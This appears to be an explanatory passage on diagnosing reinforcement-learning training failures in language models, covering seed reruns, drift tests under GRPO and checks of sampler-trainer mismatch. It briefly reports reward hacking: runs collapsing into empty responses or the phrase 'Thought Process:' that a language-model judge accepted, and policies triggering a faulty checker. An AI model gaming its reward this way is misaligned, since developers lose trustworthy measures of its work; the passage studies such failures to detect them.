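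Repeating an experiment with new seeds tests whether its result could be due to chance. Sampling new responses from saved checkpoints takes little compute and shows how uncertain each measured score is. Repeating the training takes much more compute but shows how much whole runs vary. Suppose three of six runs collapse, and those three used ordinary kernels while the stable three used matched ones. If the kernels made no difference, this split would occur by chance in 1 of 20 cases. With one run of each kind, and only the ordinary-kernel run collapsing, the chance would be 1 in 2.

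If a result recurs across seeds, it is unlikely to be luck, but it could still be either drift or reward hacking. Hacking can also appear in only some seeds, because a policy has to find an exploit before it can learn to use it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 runs with a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

Reading the responses takes people time but little computation. It can immediately reveal an exploit, as when 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. It can also reveal cut-off responses, repetition or a change of method. But a sensible new method does not prove that the model learned it from the reward, since the increase in Python code looked purposeful even though the rewards were random.

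Training on a constant reward tests for drift, but under GRPO it leaves the model unchanged, as Shao and colleagues confirmed. The test therefore has to give every response an advantage of 1. It should use one update per batch, with no clipping, no weight decay and no penalty for diverging from a reference model. It also has to leave out the division by response length, which would favour short responses even with a matched sampler.

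With these settings, the expected update is zero if the sampler and the trainer agree. The weights still move because Adam rescales even pure noise, which at its usual settings moves each weight by about a quarter of the learning rate per step. The direction of the update is therefore more informative than its size. Engineers can check it by computing the gradient on two large, independent sets of responses from the same weights. The two gradients will point in similar directions if there is drift, but their directions will be unrelated if there is only sampling noise.

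A repeatable direction would show that something other than the reward is pushing the weights, but the push may still be too small to matter in ordinary training, where positive and negative advantages partly cancel and the signal may be much stronger. If the two directions are unrelated, there may be no drift, or the sets may be too small to detect it.

Checking update directions shows whether an improvement in the trainer reaches the sampler. This requires four log-probabilities for each token, from the trainer and the sampler before and after the update. If the log-probabilities of tokens with positive advantages rise by an average of 0.010 in the trainer but only 0.001 in the sampler, most of the improvement has not reached the policy that generates the responses. The cause could be either a difference in kernels or new weights that the sampler has not yet received, and this test alone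 does not distinguish them.

These averages are easier to interpret than the share of tokens that move against their advantage, the measure in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*.

A full rerun with a zero-mismatch reference is the strongest test for mismatch, but it also takes the most compute. It needs the same data, settings and trainer kernels as the original run, and preferably several seeds. If the collapse disappears, the mismatch contributed to it, and if the collapse remains, the mismatch was not necessary for it. Identifying the operation responsible requires further runs that change one part at a time, as in the compiled-code experiments.

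When the sampler and trainer match, they can still share numerical errors, and they can both use the same outdated copy of the weights. Matching them also does not test the reward, so a policy that has learned to trigger a faulty checker can still do so just as well.
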